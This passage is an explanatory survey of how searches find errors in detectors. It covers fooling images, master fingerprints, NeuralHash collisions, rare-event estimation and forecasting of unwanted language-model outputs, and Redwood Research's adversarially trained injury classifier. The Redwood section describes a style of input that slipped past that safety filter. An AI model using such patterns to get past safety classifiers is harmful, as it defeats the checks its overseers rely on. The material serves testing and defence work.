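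The researchers represented images in two ways. The direct encoding stored a value for each pixel, and the search started from random noise and changed pixels independently. The indirect encoding used a second, small network that computed each pixel's colour from its position. Changing one part of that network could alter the whole image, and the images tended to have symmetry and repeated patterns. Visitors to the website PicBreeder had already used this encoding to breed pictures that people could recognise.

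| Images the network had learned from | Encoding | Generations | Median confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | Direct | 200 | 99.99% |
| MNIST digits | Indirect | 200 | 99.99% |
| ImageNet photographs | Direct | 20,000 | 21.59% |
| ImageNet photographs | Indirect | 5,000 | 88.11% |

With the direct encoding, the search took fewer than 50 generations to find images that LeNet labelled as each of the ten digits with at least 99.99% confidence. The images looked like television static to a person. AlexNet was harder to fool with static, but the search still reached at least 99% confidence for 45 of the 1,000 classes. With the indirect encoding, AlexNet's median confidence for the generated images was about as high as for real photographs.

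The indirect images often contained some feature of their class. The "starfish" had the blue of water and the orange of a starfish, and the "baseball" had red stitching on a white background. An image only had to contain something that set its class apart from the other 999. Many images repeated a feature, and when the researchers removed some of the copies, AlexNet's confidence often fell slightly. This suggests that it relied on small details more than on their arrangement.

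The confidence figures can also mislead, because they compare classes with each other. The last step of these networks, called softmax, converts a raw score zᵢ for each class into a share of 100%:

confidence in class i = e^(zᵢ) / (e^(z₁) + e^(z₂) + … + e^(zₙ)).

If one class has a raw score of 12 and the other 999 have 0, the network's confidence in that class is 99.4%. This high confidence shows that the image fits one class much better than the others, but the image may not fit any of them well, and neither network had an output for "none of these".

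To make the network harder to fool, Nguyen and colleagues put 6,000 of the images that had fooled LeNet into an eleventh class, "fooling images", and trained a new network. They then evolved images against the new network, added 1,000 of those to the class, and trained again. After 15 rounds, a quarter of the training images were fooling images, but the search still found new images that the network misclassified with 99.99% confidence.

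The same remedy worked much better for AlexNet. After one round with 9,000 fooling images, the median confidence that evolution could reach fell from 88.1% to 11.7%. The retrained network also put 45 of 70 recognisable PicBreeder images into the new class, although it had not been trained on any such images. It had apparently learned the general look of images made with the indirect encoding. The researchers suspected that such images are easier to tell from photographs than from handwritten digits. The improvement may be specific to that encoding, because the repeat search used no other candidate generator.

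Nguyen and colleagues also tried gradient ascent on the ImageNet network. They started from the average of all ImageNet pictures with a little noise added, and again produced mostly unrecognisable images that the network classified with 99.99% confidence. These images looked different from both kinds of evolved image, so blocking one kind would not necessarily block the others.

Some of the evolved images also fooled networks that weren't used in the search. When the researchers trained a second copy of the ImageNet network from a different random starting point, it gave 64% of the images the same label as the first. Both networks had at least 99% confidence for only 6% of them. AlexNet and GoogLeNet, which have different designs, gave the same label to about one image in five.

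Both networks are long obsolete, so these percentages are no guide to how often the same search would fool a current image classifier.

### Fingerprints that match many people

Static that a classifier labels as a digit is of little use to an attacker if a person is watching or the system checks its inputs. In *DeepMasterPrints*, Bontrager, Roy and colleagues (2017) searched for false alarms that still look like fingerprints. Each print was meant to match as many people as possible, like the "wolf" inputs of Une and colleagues.

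They focused mainly on smartphones, whose fingerprint sensors are too small to read a whole fingertip. A phone therefore stores several partial prints during setup and accepts a finger that matches any of them. Partial prints are less distinctive than full ones, and each stored print gives a stranger's finger another chance to match.

The method has two parts. First, the researchers trained a generator, a neural network that turns 100 random numbers into a picture of a partial fingerprint. They trained it against a second network, which was trained to distinguish real prints from generated ones, until the generated prints had the ridges and texture of real ones. The 100 numbers are called latent variables because the only way to find out what each one does is to look at the resulting picture.

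Second, they searched for the best 100 numbers with an evolutionary method called CMA-ES. Each generation, it draws a batch of candidates from a bell-shaped distribution over the 100 numbers, scores them, and shifts and reshapes the distribution towards those that did best. If high values of two of the numbers tend to occur together in successful candidates, the next batch will contain more of that combination. A candidate's score was the number of different people whose stored prints matched its picture, according to VeriFinger, a commercial fingerprint matcher. Each search ran for three days.

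The data came from 720 people with 12 partial prints each. The researchers used half of the people for the search and the other half to test whether the evolved print also matched people outside the search. They repeated the search at three settings of the matcher's false match rate, the chance that it wrongly matches two prints from different people. The evolved print matched 23% of the people in the test half at a rate of 0.1%, and 77% at a rate of 1%.

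Any print gets 12 chances to match each person, so these figures should be compared with how often an average print would match by accident. FIDO's formula for several enrolled fingers also works for several stored prints. If the 12 comparisons were independent, an average print would have a 1.2% chance of matching a given person at the 0.1% setting and an 11.4% chance at the 1% setting. By this estimate, the evolved prints matched people at about 19 times and 7 times the chance rate.

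The true baseline is probably lower, because twelve prints from one finger resemble each other, so a print that fails to match one will tend to fail against the rest. *Diversity and Novelty MasterPrints* (Charity, Memon and colleagues, 2022) provides a rough check, using the same prints with a newer version of VeriFinger and a different generator. It tested sets of ten unevolved generated prints, which gives 120 comparisons per person. The formula predicts that a set will match 11% of people at the 0.1% setting and 70% at the 1% setting. In the test half, the sets matched 7% and 54%.

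Some of the evolved prints' advantage came from the generator. Bontrager and colleagues found that even before evolution, its prints falsely matched about twice as often as real ones, perhaps because it produced common features too often. Doubling the false match rate in the formula gives baselines of 2.4% and 21.5%. The evolved prints' match rates were still about nine and three and a half times these baselines.

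An earlier method used hill climbing to alter a list of minutiae, without producing a picture. At a false match rate of 0.1%, its best single result matched 6.6% of people, while the evolved picture matched 22.5%. At the strictest setting, a rate of 0.01%, the earlier method matched slightly more people, 1.9% against 1.1%. That difference may be luck, because the evolved picture matched only four of the 360 people.

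Bontrager and colleagues then tried their prints on two matchers they had not used in the search. Bozorth3 is an older program that NIST distributes for free, and Innovatrics is a commercial product. The table gives results for prints from a generator trained on the same kind of electronic scans as the stored prints. The VeriFinger column uses a different evolved print at each setting, while the other two columns use one print throughout.

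| False match rate | Chance baseline | VeriFinger | Bozorth3 | Innovatrics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.12% | 1.1% | 0% | 0.8% |
| 0.1% | 1.2% | 22.5% | 2.8% | 3.6% |
| 1% | 11.4% | 76.7% | 31.4% | 25.3% |

The paper describes these prints as about 30 times better than an average fingerprint on Bozorth3 and about 10 times better than a random image on Innovatrics. It calculates the 30 by dividing the share of people matched by the false match rate for a single comparison, which ignores the 12 chances to match each person. The prints did two to three times better than the chance baseline on both matchers at the 0.1% and 1% settings. So some of the weakness the search found was common to all three matchers, but most of the advantage was specific to VeriFinger.

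The team also evolved a print with a generator trained on ink impressions of thumbs. On Bozorth3, the print matched 23% of people at the 0.1% setting and 90% at the 1% setting. On Innovatrics, it matched 0.8% and 10.6%, no better than the baseline. An attacker who couldn't query the target matcher could not have known which print to use.

Most systems allow more than one attempt, so an attacker can try several prints. Charity and colleagues evolved sets of ten and compared two ways to keep the prints from matching the same people. The first removed everyone whom earlier prints had matched, then searched for a print that matched as many of the remaining people as possible. The second rewarded a print for matching a very different group of people from each earlier print. At the 0.1% setting, a single evolved print matched 18% of the test half on average, while the sets of ten matched 33% and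 41%. At the 1% setting, a single print matched 73%, while the sets matched 94% and 97%.

Both teams fed pictures directly to the matching software. To unlock a phone, an attacker would also need to make a physical fake that the phone's sensor reads correctly, and neither team tried this.

### Pictures that share a hash

Apple's NeuralHash shows how soon a search can begin once outsiders have a copy of the detector. NeuralHash is a perceptual hash, a program that reduces a picture to a short code. The code should stay the same if someone resizes or compresses the picture, but differ for any other picture. Apple planned to use it to find known images of child sexual abuse among photos uploaded to iCloud. The phone would compare each photo's 96-bit code with an encrypted list of codes for known images. An innocent photo whose code was on the list would be a false alarm.

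A collision occurs when two different pictures have the same code. *Bugs in our Pockets* (2021), a critique of scanning on people's own devices, argues that collisions are unavoidable because a perceptual hash has to give similar codes to similar pictures. It also warns that on-device scanning makes attacks easier, because an attacker can query the detector repeatedly and perhaps extract it. Apple's design prevented the phone from determining whether a photo matched the list, but the program that computed the codes was part of the operating system.

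Apple announced the plan on 5 August 2021 and was defending it against critics the next day, as Gurman (2021) reported in *Apple says new feature to find child abuse images doesn’t create a backdoor*. On 18 August, someone using the name AsuharietYgvar published a working copy of NeuralHash taken from Apple's software. Vice's *Apple Defends Its Anti-Child Abuse Imagery Tech After Claims of Hash Collisions* reported that the first collision followed within hours, and Educated Guesswork's *What does the NeuralHash collision mean?* credits it to Cory Cornelius.

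The way the hash works helps explain the speed. NeuralHash uses a neural network to compute 96 numbers from a picture, then keeps only the sign of each number, as a 0 or a 1. These bits give a gradient search little to work with, because each one either matches or doesn't. But someone with a copy of the network can read the 96 numbers before the last step, see how far each one is from the desired sign, and use backpropagation to adjust the picture.

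Collisions also occur between pictures that nobody has altered. A day after the first collision, Roboflow's *neuralhash collisions* (2021) described a search through 1.43 million ImageNet pictures. The search found 595 collisions, not counting exact duplicates. Inspection by hand showed that almost all were the same picture with a new size, a small crop or a different watermark, so NeuralHash had worked correctly. The two real errors matched a nail with a ski and a hatchet with a nematode worm.

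The search covered about a trillion different pairs, so two errors is a very low rate. Roboflow judged this rate plausibly similar to the one Apple had reported, and thought NeuralHash had done better than expected.

Apple replied that the published code was a generic version, not the final one, and that it had never meant the algorithm to be secret. Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, told Vice that he expected collisions in the final version too. Apple also said that nothing would happen to an account until it had about 30 matches, and that a second, secret hash on its servers would then check the matching pictures before human reviewers saw them.

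Apple (2021) explained the threshold of 30 in a review of the system's security. In a test on 100 million innocent photos, NeuralHash produced three false matches with the list. To be cautious, Apple assumed a rate of one in a million and chose the threshold to keep the chance of wrongly flagging a given account below one in a trillion. At the assumed rate, a library of a million photos would contain one false match on average, and if errors are independent, the chance of 30 or more would be about 1 in 10³³.

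That calculation uses the natural error rate, so it doesn't apply when someone builds collisions on purpose. A person who can make one such picture can make 30 and send them all to the same victim. Apple said it added the second hash for this reason, and that human reviewers would reject any harmless pictures that got past it. Nicholas Weaver, a security researcher quoted by Vice, thought an attacker could therefore do little more than waste the reviewers' time. Roboflow said it was unclear how hard it would be to make a picture that fooled both hashes and looked genuine to a reviewer.

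Apple first postponed the scanner, citing feedback from customers, researchers and advocacy groups. It then abandoned the plan in December 2022, as MacRumors' *Apple Abandons Controversial Plans to Detect Known CSAM in iCloud Photos* (2022) reported. IAPP's *Apple details CSAM scanning halt* (2023) summarises Apple's later explanation, which cited the risk that scanning would create new openings for data thieves and lead to bulk surveillance, but did not cite collisions.

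The decision then brought complaints about undetected abuse material. Two people whose childhood abuse images had circulated on iCloud sued Apple for failing to look for such material. A US judge dismissed the case in July 2026, ruling that federal law doesn't require Apple to search for it, according to The Straits Times' *Apple wins dismissal of lawsuit over child sexual abuse material on iCloud*. West Virginia's attorney-general has filed a similar suit.

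### Strange inputs and realistic ones

The images that fooled LeNet and AlexNet mostly looked nothing like the training images. Nguyen and colleagues' leading explanation is that classifiers like these learn only the boundaries between classes, and those boundaries assign every possible image to a class. MNIST digits have 784 pixels with 256 possible values each, so the number of possible images has 1,889 digits. LeNet learned from 60,000 of them. Its region for "5" therefore consists almost entirely of images unlike any handwritten five, and training did nothing to lower its confidence there.

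A search for high scores tends to move away from ordinary data. The filter in the previous section computed 3a + b and flagged totals of at least 10. The input (4, 2) scores 14 and (400, 200) scores 1,400, even if no ordinary input has ever had values above 5. A searcher who always keeps the highest-scoring candidate will move to larger and larger values for as long as the detector accepts them. Neural networks are more complicated, but Nguyen and colleagues cite work showing that some behave in a partly linear way and therefore have large regions of high confidence.

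They suggested estimating p(x), the probability that an image occurs at all, and discounting a confident label when p(x) is low. In 2014 no model could estimate this well for images as varied as ImageNet's. A detector's owner could use such a model to reject strange inputs. Bontrager and colleagues' fingerprint generator shows that a searcher can also use a related model, to avoid proposing strange inputs in the first place.

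A realistic generator makes the search space much smaller. A partial print of 128 by 128 pixels has 16,384 pixel values, but the generator needs only 100 numbers to produce one. The matchers found no minutiae in random noise, so it would have been a poor starting point. However, the search can't find any false alarm that the generator can't produce. Bontrager and colleagues acknowledge that their generator covers only some kinds of fingerprint. It would be very unlikely to produce the print that Une and colleagues described, which has a minutia in every position.

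But the evolved prints have about 20 minutiae each, so they would pass a check that rejects prints with too many minutiae. Realistic false alarms are also more useful to the detector's owner, because similar inputs may turn up in ordinary use and blocking strange-looking inputs won't remove them.

Even with a realistic generator, the search moved towards the edge of what the generator could produce. Some of the evolved prints were visibly distorted, and their average latent variable was more than three standard deviations outside the range used in training. Keeping the variables within their usual range would have given more natural prints, but probably fewer matches.

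Realism doesn't always make false alarms rarer. NeuralHash is still on Apple's devices, although Apple never launched its scanner, and Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel tested it on unaltered photographs in *Breaking Widely Deployed Perceptual Hash Functions*. In a set of 202,599 photographs of celebrities' faces, they found 12 collisions between clearly different pictures. The first appeared after about 70,000 photographs, whereas an ideal 96-bit hash would need about 280 trillion. Apple reproduced the results. A set of photographs without people produced no collisions.

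Collisions per pair of pictures were roughly 300 times as common among these faces as in Roboflow's search of ImageNet. Faces resemble each other, and 30 of the 96 bits had the same value in more than 65% of the face pictures. Some bits also tended to change together. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel calculated that NeuralHash was only about as good for faces as an ideal 31-bit hash.

These were collisions between any two pictures in the set, which are much easier to find than a match for one particular picture. A set of 70,000 photographs contains about 2.4 billion pairs, any of which could collide. At the same rate, finding a match for one given face would mean trying about 1.7 billion photographs on average. Someone with a copy of the network could instead use its gradient to build a match from almost any picture.

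## Searching one's own detector to test it

A detector's owner can find errors by running any of the searches described so far, but also needs to know how common errors are and whether a fix has removed them.

A guided search finds errors quickly by changing the mix of inputs, so its results don't show how often those errors would occur in ordinary use. Random sampling can estimate that rate, but slowly. If a detector is wrong on one input in a million, the owner needs about 100 million random tries to estimate the rate to within about 10%. If no errors turn up, the 3/n rule gives only an upper limit on the rate.

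### Climbing to a rare error in steps

Multilevel splitting, which Kahn and Harris described in 1951, gets round this by measuring several common events that lead up to the rare one. Suppose the square detector's threshold is 0.80 and the generator never issues the instruction for a square, so every flag is a false alarm. The owner can then estimate the false alarm rate as follows:

1. Draw 10,000 pictures from the generator and score them.
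2. Set a level at the score that a tenth of them exceed. Keep those 1,000 pictures and discard the rest.
3. Copy the survivors at random until there are 10,000 pictures again.
4. Make many small random changes to each copy, undoing any change that takes its score below the level.
5. Score the new pictures and return to step 2. Stop when the level reaches the detector's threshold.

With invented scores, the levels might look like this:

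| Level | Score to exceed | Share of current pictures above it | Share of fresh pictures above it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.21 | 0.1 | 1 in 10 |
| 2 | 0.36 | 0.1 | 1 in 100 |
| 3 | 0.49 | 0.1 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 4 | 0.61 | 0.1 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 5 | 0.71 | 0.1 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 6 | 0.80 | 0.1 | 1 in 1,000,000 |

The last column comes from multiplying the shares in the third. If L₁, L₂ and so on are the levels and t is the threshold, then

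P(score > t) = P(score > L₁) × P(score > L₂, given score > L₁) × … × P(score > t, given score > the level before it).

Here that is 0.1⁶, or one in a million, although the owner never had to wait for anything rarer than a one-in-ten event.

Step 4 is like hill climbing, except that the changes must leave the pictures in the same proportions as if the owner had drawn fresh ones and kept only those above the level. This is easy with coin-tossed strings, because every allowed string is equally likely. With other generators, the owner must sometimes reject a change to a less likely input. For example, if the new input is half as likely as the old one, the owner accepts the change half the time. Evolutionary search has no such rule, so it can find false alarms but doesn't show how rare they are.

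Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, applied splitting to neural networks. Their main test used a small network that predicts whether two cars will collide, along with 500 properties that its answers should have. The network was small enough for exact methods to establish that 172 of the properties could fail and the other 328 could not. Splitting found a failure for all 172 and none for the rest. Plain sampling with 10 billion inputs found no failure for 8 of the 172, whose failures were among the rarest. Plain sampling took about three minutes per property, while splitting typically took three seconds.

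How much computation the search saves depends on how rare the error is. Webb and colleagues used 10,000 candidates and made 1,000 small changes to each, which takes about 10 million runs of the network per level. A one-in-a-million error takes six levels, or 60 million runs, but the same number of random inputs would turn up about 60 such errors. A one-in-a-trillion error takes only twelve levels, or 120 million runs, while random sampling would take a trillion runs on average to find one.

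If no error exists, the levels rise forever without reaching the threshold, so Webb and colleagues stopped when the running estimate fell below a chosen limit and reported zero. They note that this may not suit an owner facing a real adversary, because errors can exist in a set of inputs too small for the method to detect. The finger-vein image made entirely of ambiguous pixels is an extreme case. It matches everyone, but choosing each pixel's label at random would produce it only about once in 10^2,290 tries.

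Splitting can also miss errors that aren't especially rare. Suppose half of a detector's false alarms are near-squares and the other half are a strange texture whose close variants all score near zero. The search can reach the near-squares by following rising scores, but it has no such path to the texture, so most runs will report about half the true rate.

### Rare outputs of language models

More recent work applies these methods to language models, where the rare event is an unwanted output. In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman and Gillman (2026) describe the field as still at an early stage, and results so far are mixed.

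In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024), Wu and Hilton asked how often random text would make a small model choose a particular token (a word or part of one) as its next output. One method they used, importance sampling, draws text from an altered generator that makes this event more common, then corrects for the change. If the altered generator makes a text that triggers the token 1,000 times as likely, each appearance of that text counts as a thousandth of a hit. The method fails when the altered generator produces no hits, which often happened for the rarest tokens and led to an estimate of zero.

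Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, tried splitting on the same problem. They changed the numbers that the model's last layer computes from the text, rather than the text itself. These numbers can vary smoothly. They tested 256 tokens with probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. Wu and Hilton had measured these probabilities by running the models on about 4.3 billion random texts.

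When overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, splitting beat every other method on two of the three models and tied with the best on the third. When underestimates counted for much more, a rival method did better because it tended to estimate too high, so an owner checking for disasters might prefer it. Splitting also gave some estimates that were far too low, because it sampled from a simplified description of the model's internal numbers that didn't always match the real ones. It also finds a set of internal numbers rather than text the owner could inspect.

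*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) kept the input fixed and split the unfinished outputs. In one test, a small model continued a story, and the rare event was an ending that a classifier scored as toxic, which happened about once in 80,000 tries. The method paused the model at intervals, sorted the unfinished stories into groups, and gave rare groups more continuations and common groups fewer. Each story carried a weight to correct for the uneven sampling.

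Grouping the stories by the toxicity score alone was 0.38 times as efficient as plain sampling. Half a story may contain nothing toxic yet, so its score doesn't predict the ending well. The best version grouped early drafts by the model's internal state, switched to the score later, and was 2.16 times as efficient as plain sampling. This gain was modest compared with the one for the car network, where the score showed clearly how close each input was to a failure.

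### Forecasting the worst of many inputs

An owner who can test only 1,000 inputs may still want to know what the worst of 100,000 will look like. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to extrapolate. A language model's output is partly random, so the same prompt may produce an unwanted output on some runs and not on others. The researchers measured the probability p of an unwanted output for each prompt, which they could extrapolate from even when every run looked fine.

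They convert each p to a score,

ψ = −log(−log p),

and rely on extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that describes how the largest values in a sample grow with its size. Under fairly general conditions, the highest scores follow a nearly straight line,

log(1/n) = aψ + b,

where one prompt in n scores ψ or more. Jones and colleagues fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test set, then extend the line to a larger n.

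This means each tenfold increase in the number of prompts shrinks −log p for the worst one by a constant factor. Suppose the worst probability expected in 100 prompts is 10⁻⁸ and the worst in 1,000 is 10⁻⁶. The exponent has shrunk by a quarter, from 8 to 6, so the forecast shrinks it by another quarter for each further tenfold increase.

| Number of prompts | Exponent | Worst probability expected |
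|---|---|---|
| 100 | −8 | 1 in 100 million |
| 1,000 | −6 | 1 in a million |
| 10,000 | −4.5 | about 1 in 32,000 |
| 100,000 | −3.375 | about 1 in 2,400 |

Small risks from many prompts can also add up. If each of 100,000 prompts has a 1 in 100,000 chance of producing an unwanted output, the chance of at least one such output is 63%. Jones and colleagues therefore also forecast this combined risk, along with the share of prompts whose probability exceeds a chosen limit.

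Their main test used 100,000 generated prompts for each of 19 dangerous substances, all seeking information that a model should withhold. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000, then compared each forecast with the actual worst. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true probability 72% of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so some of the other forecasts must have been very far off. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. It also underestimated the probability 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the new method. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they falsely reassure the owner.

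Jones and colleagues list several weaknesses. A line through ten points depends heavily on which prompts were in the test, and the test may be too small to show how the extreme scores behave. The largest deployments in the study were at most a thousand times the size of the test, while real ones can involve billions of prompts. The method also assumes that future prompts come from the same source as the test prompts, which is false when an attacker adapts to earlier answers.

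Like splitting, extrapolation has trouble with isolated blind spots. It can predict an error that ordinary inputs approach gradually, but a blind spot with no high-scoring neighbours in the test set doesn't affect the top ten scores.

### Tests written by a model

All these methods need a supply of inputs. In 2022, Perez and others proposed using a language model to write them. The system under test responds to each input, and a classifier picks out the bad responses. This is the same generate, test and select loop, with every stage automated. Jones and colleagues used a version of it to produce their prompts, sampling 100,000 times from one short instruction per substance.

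They also used their forecasts to decide which model should write the tests. A stronger model may write better prompts but cost 10 to 100 times as much, so the same budget buys fewer. Using forecasts from a small sample from each of two models, they chose the better value 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always making the more common choice. When the two models' results differed by more than a factor of 100, they were right 79% of the time.

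The results will leave out any bad response that the picking classifier can't recognise, however many tests the owner runs. Suppose 100,000 tests produce 100 bad responses, and the classifier recognises 60 of them. The other 40 are of a kind that it always passes. In a million tests, it would recognise about 600 bad responses and still miss all of that kind, so the test would look more thorough without being any better at finding those errors.

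Jones and colleagues faced a simple form of this problem. To save computing, they mostly measured the probability of one exact sentence or one keyword, so a response that gave the same information in other words didn't count. A smaller experiment counted the keyword anywhere in the response, and the forecasts remained fairly accurate. But the keyword might still appear in an unhelpful response or be missing from a helpful one.

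The inputs that a search picks also need checking. *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) describes a classifier that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, built to flag story sentences in which someone gets hurt. To find more misses, the team had a language model paraphrase examples that people had written to fool the classifier, and kept only the paraphrases that the classifier didn't flag. People judged that only 21% of the 12,514 paraphrases collected for training contained an injury, and the classifier was right not to flag most of the rest.

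### Comparing two detectors

Differential testing runs two detectors on the same inputs and keeps the inputs on which they disagree. Each input either has the property or doesn't, so one detector must be wrong about each input kept. Someone still has to decide which, but only for those inputs, which reduces the need for ground truth.

At a threshold of 0.80, the square detector was wrong on 59 of 10,000 ordinary pictures. Suppose the owner trains a second detector that is also wrong on 59, and 20 of those errors are on the same pictures. The two detectors then disagree on 78 pictures. Checking those 78 lets the owner find 39 errors of each detector without inspecting all 10,000, but it does not reveal the 20 errors they share.

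Similar detectors share more errors. Nguyen and colleagues evolved images to fool AlexNet. Comparing AlexNet with a retrained copy of itself would have exposed only about a third of these images, while comparing it with GoogLeNet, which has a different design, would have exposed most of them.

A search can also directly maximize the difference between the two detectors' scores. This finds disputed inputs faster, but steers the search away from blind spots the detectors share.

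### Whether retraining closes a blind spot

Once the owner has found some errors, the obvious next step is to add them to the training data. The detector will probably get those inputs right afterwards, but it matters more whether it also gets similar inputs right or the next search finds a new error just as easily.

Kayacık, Zincir-Heywood and Heywood (2010), in *Can a good offense be a good defense?*, built an artificial arms race to look for weaknesses in anomaly detectors. The detectors monitored the requests that Linux programs made to the operating system and reported the share that looked abnormal. To find attacks the detectors would miss, an evolutionary search generated attacks on four programs and tried to lower this share, using only what each detector reported. In a companion paper, *Evolutionary Computation as an Artificial Attacker*, the same team found this search as effective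 as methods that used inside knowledge of the detectors.

The table gives the share of abnormal requests for the original attack and the best evolved one, against four of the five detectors.

| Detector | Traceroute | Restore | Samba | Ftpd |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stide | 61.3% → 11.0% | 84.7% → 46.3% | 10.2% → 3.0% | 22.8% → 19.3% |
| pH | 66.3% → 18.3% | 87.5% → 48.6% | 16.0% → 8.1% | 25.5% → 16.1% |
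| Markov model | 38.8% → 0.2% | 44.3% → 21.1% | 9.0% → 5.5% | 7.2% → 4.5% |
| Neural network | 31.2% → 1.6% | 14.0% → 5.6% | 5.7% → 5.8% | 6.9% → 1.3% |

The search did much worse on some programs than others because it controlled only part of the attack. An attacker first has to break into the program, and has little control over how the program behaves during the break-in. On Restore, the search cut the share of requests that Stide flagged as abnormal from 88% to 0.4% in the part it controlled, but 78% of the requests during the break-in still looked abnormal. Earlier researchers overstated how easily attackers could avoid these detectors because they assumed that break-ins would not set them off.

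The pH detector and a variant of it also slow a program down, doubling the delay with each abnormal request among the last 128. Forty such requests would delay the next one by about 350 years. These delays stopped all the original attacks and all but one of the evolved ones. However, Kayacık and colleagues warn that the delays could also freeze a legitimate program that behaves in an unfamiliar way.

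The owner learned from this search where the defence was weak and which parts were worth keeping. But the detectors stayed the same while the attacker evolved. Kayacık and colleagues left retraining the detectors to future work, so their results don't show whether it would have helped.

Other experiments did retrain the detector, with varied results. In Nguyen and colleagues' work, retraining failed to protect LeNet but helped AlexNet. Webb and colleagues used splitting to follow a digit classifier as it trained to resist changes of up to 0.1 in each pixel's brightness, on a scale from 0 to 1. Errors also became rarer for changes of up to 0.2, but for changes of up to 0.3 they started to become more common after about 20 passes through the training data. An owner who tested only changes of up to 0.1 would have missed this increase.

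### Redwood's injury classifier

Ziegler and colleagues made a more ambitious attempt to train a classifier that would practically never miss an injury, on any input anyone could devise. A language model read three sentences of a story and proposed a fourth. If the classifier flagged that sentence, the model generated another.

They trained a first version on 166,210 labelled examples, then added three batches of attempts to fool it: 1,492 that contractors wrote by hand, the 12,514 paraphrases, and 4,904 that contractors wrote with the help of software. The software showed which words affected the score most and suggested replacements that would lower it. To keep the comparison fair, the team removed an ordinary example for each new one they added.

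The team set the thresholds so low that each classifier rejected about 30% of ordinary examples. This barely affected the quality of the stories. Without a filter, 2.4% of the model's sentences contained an injury, compared with an estimated 0.003% with the first classifier and 0.002% with the last. Both classifiers had missed 2 of the 2,447 injuries in a test set of about 100,000 examples, so the difference between the estimates isn't meaningful. The team might have needed a million labelled examples to distinguish a rate of 3 in 100,000 from one half as large, because they could then expect about 30 misses at the higher rate and 15 at the lower. Splitting would have been hard to use here, because a small change to a sentence may remove the injury, and a person would have to check each version.

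Retraining made the classifier harder to fool. Contractors using the software needed about 13 minutes to find a miss in the first version and 26 minutes in the last, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Can This AI Save Teenage Spy Alex Rider From A Terrible Fate?*. The time also rose for the versions in between, which were trained only on handwritten examples and paraphrases. So training on the results of one kind of search gave some protection against another, rather than just moving the blind spot.

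Even so, the protection was weak. After publication, a member of the team spent about 40 minutes with the software and found an obvious miss, an example containing a sentence that begins "His eyes exploded, and he died instantly". The classifier put the chance of an injury at 0.10%, below its threshold of about 0.18%. The example opens with a gentle romantic scene, mentions the injury briefly and ends with a string of unrelated phrases. Astral Codex Ten describes several other misses that follow the same pattern, so the blind spot covered a type of input rather than a single example.

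In *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project*, Redwood Research says it suspects that much of the improvement came from the classifier learning to recognise the style of the contractors' examples, without getting better at recognising injuries elsewhere. The classifier had not learned those examples well either. With the threshold raised to 50%, it let through more than 99% of the software-assisted examples the team had set aside for checking, although most such examples contained injuries.

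Redwood saw ways to improve the approach. The team had asked contractors for the lowest possible score, which encouraged them to write borderline injuries, so the training data contained few blatant ones. The team had also updated the classifier only once while collecting examples with the software, which let contractors reuse the same tricks. Redwood thought that frequent retraining on small batches would have blocked each trick sooner and forced contractors to find new ones. It also suspected that a classifier that could no longer recognise attacks by their style would have to learn what an injury looks like. The team did not test either idea during the project.

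## Detectors that decide partly at random

Retraining made Redwood's classifier harder to fool, but a person with the right software could still find an obvious error in under an hour. A detector's owner who can't remove every error may be able to make each one harder to exploit reliably by making the detector's decisions partly random.

Suppose two detectors, A and B, are each right on 9,999 of 10,000 possible inputs. A's only error is a false alarm on input x, and B's is a false alarm on input y. A searcher who knows this can always cause a false alarm by submitting x to A or y to B, so each detector has a worst-case error rate of 1. If the owner instead tosses a coin for each query and uses A on heads and B on tails, x and y each set off a false alarm only half the time, and the worst-case error rate falls to 1/2. If all inputs are equally common, the natural error rate stays at 1 in 10,000,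 because there are twice as many bad inputs but each causes an error half as often.

If no input fools more than one of k detectors, choosing among them with equal probability lowers the worst-case error rate to 1/k. Random choice doesn't help against an input that fools all of them. It also makes more errors on ordinary inputs than the best detector alone if the others are less accurate. For example, if detector A is wrong on 0.1% of ordinary inputs and B on 1%, choosing evenly between them gives an error rate of 0.55% on those inputs.

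A searcher who can retry loses little. Input x works with probability 1/2, so it takes two tries on average, and the chance that ten tries all fail is 1 in 1,024. Blind search takes as long as before because its duration depends on the average error rate. The coin helps most when a failed try has serious consequences for the searcher, such as alerting a guard, or when the searcher needs every try to succeed.

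### Watermark detectors that test random subsets

Random decisions can also make a detector's answers less informative. *Randomized Detection for Spread-Spectrum Watermarking* (Venkatesan and Jakubowski, 2005) applies this idea to a watermark that adds a small secret value, called a chip, to each of many coefficients describing a picture. An ordinary detector measures how strongly the coefficients correlate with the chips.

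A searcher can exploit that detector by choosing ten coefficients, giving each a huge positive or negative value, and setting all the others to zero. There are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations of signs to try. When the signs match the chips, the correlation is high and the detector flags a picture that contains almost nothing of the original. This false alarm also reveals the signs of ten chips. The searcher can repeat this for other coefficients, find the size of each chip by trial and error, and subtract the watermark. If the detector returns the correlation itself, the searcher needs to guess only two or three signs at a time.

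Venkatesan and Jakubowski's detector instead draws many secret random subsets of the watermarked coefficients, computes a correlation for each subset, and uses the median. In their experiments, it drew 500 subsets, each containing 1.25% of the coefficients. A subset has a 1 − (1 − 0.0125)¹⁰, or about 12%, chance of including at least one of the searcher's ten coefficients. The other 88% of subsets show no watermark, so the median stays near zero. In tests on ten pictures, correctly guessing ten signs raised the ordinary correlation enough to trigger a flag but left the median close to zero.

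By the same formula, reaching half the subsets takes about 55 altered coefficients. This fits the experiments, in which 32 correct guesses gave borderline medians and complete success took between 64 and 128. Trying every combination of 32 signs would take about 4.3 billion queries. Venkatesan and Jakubowski also suggest delaying each answer, and with a delay of a tenth of a second, those queries would take about 14 years.

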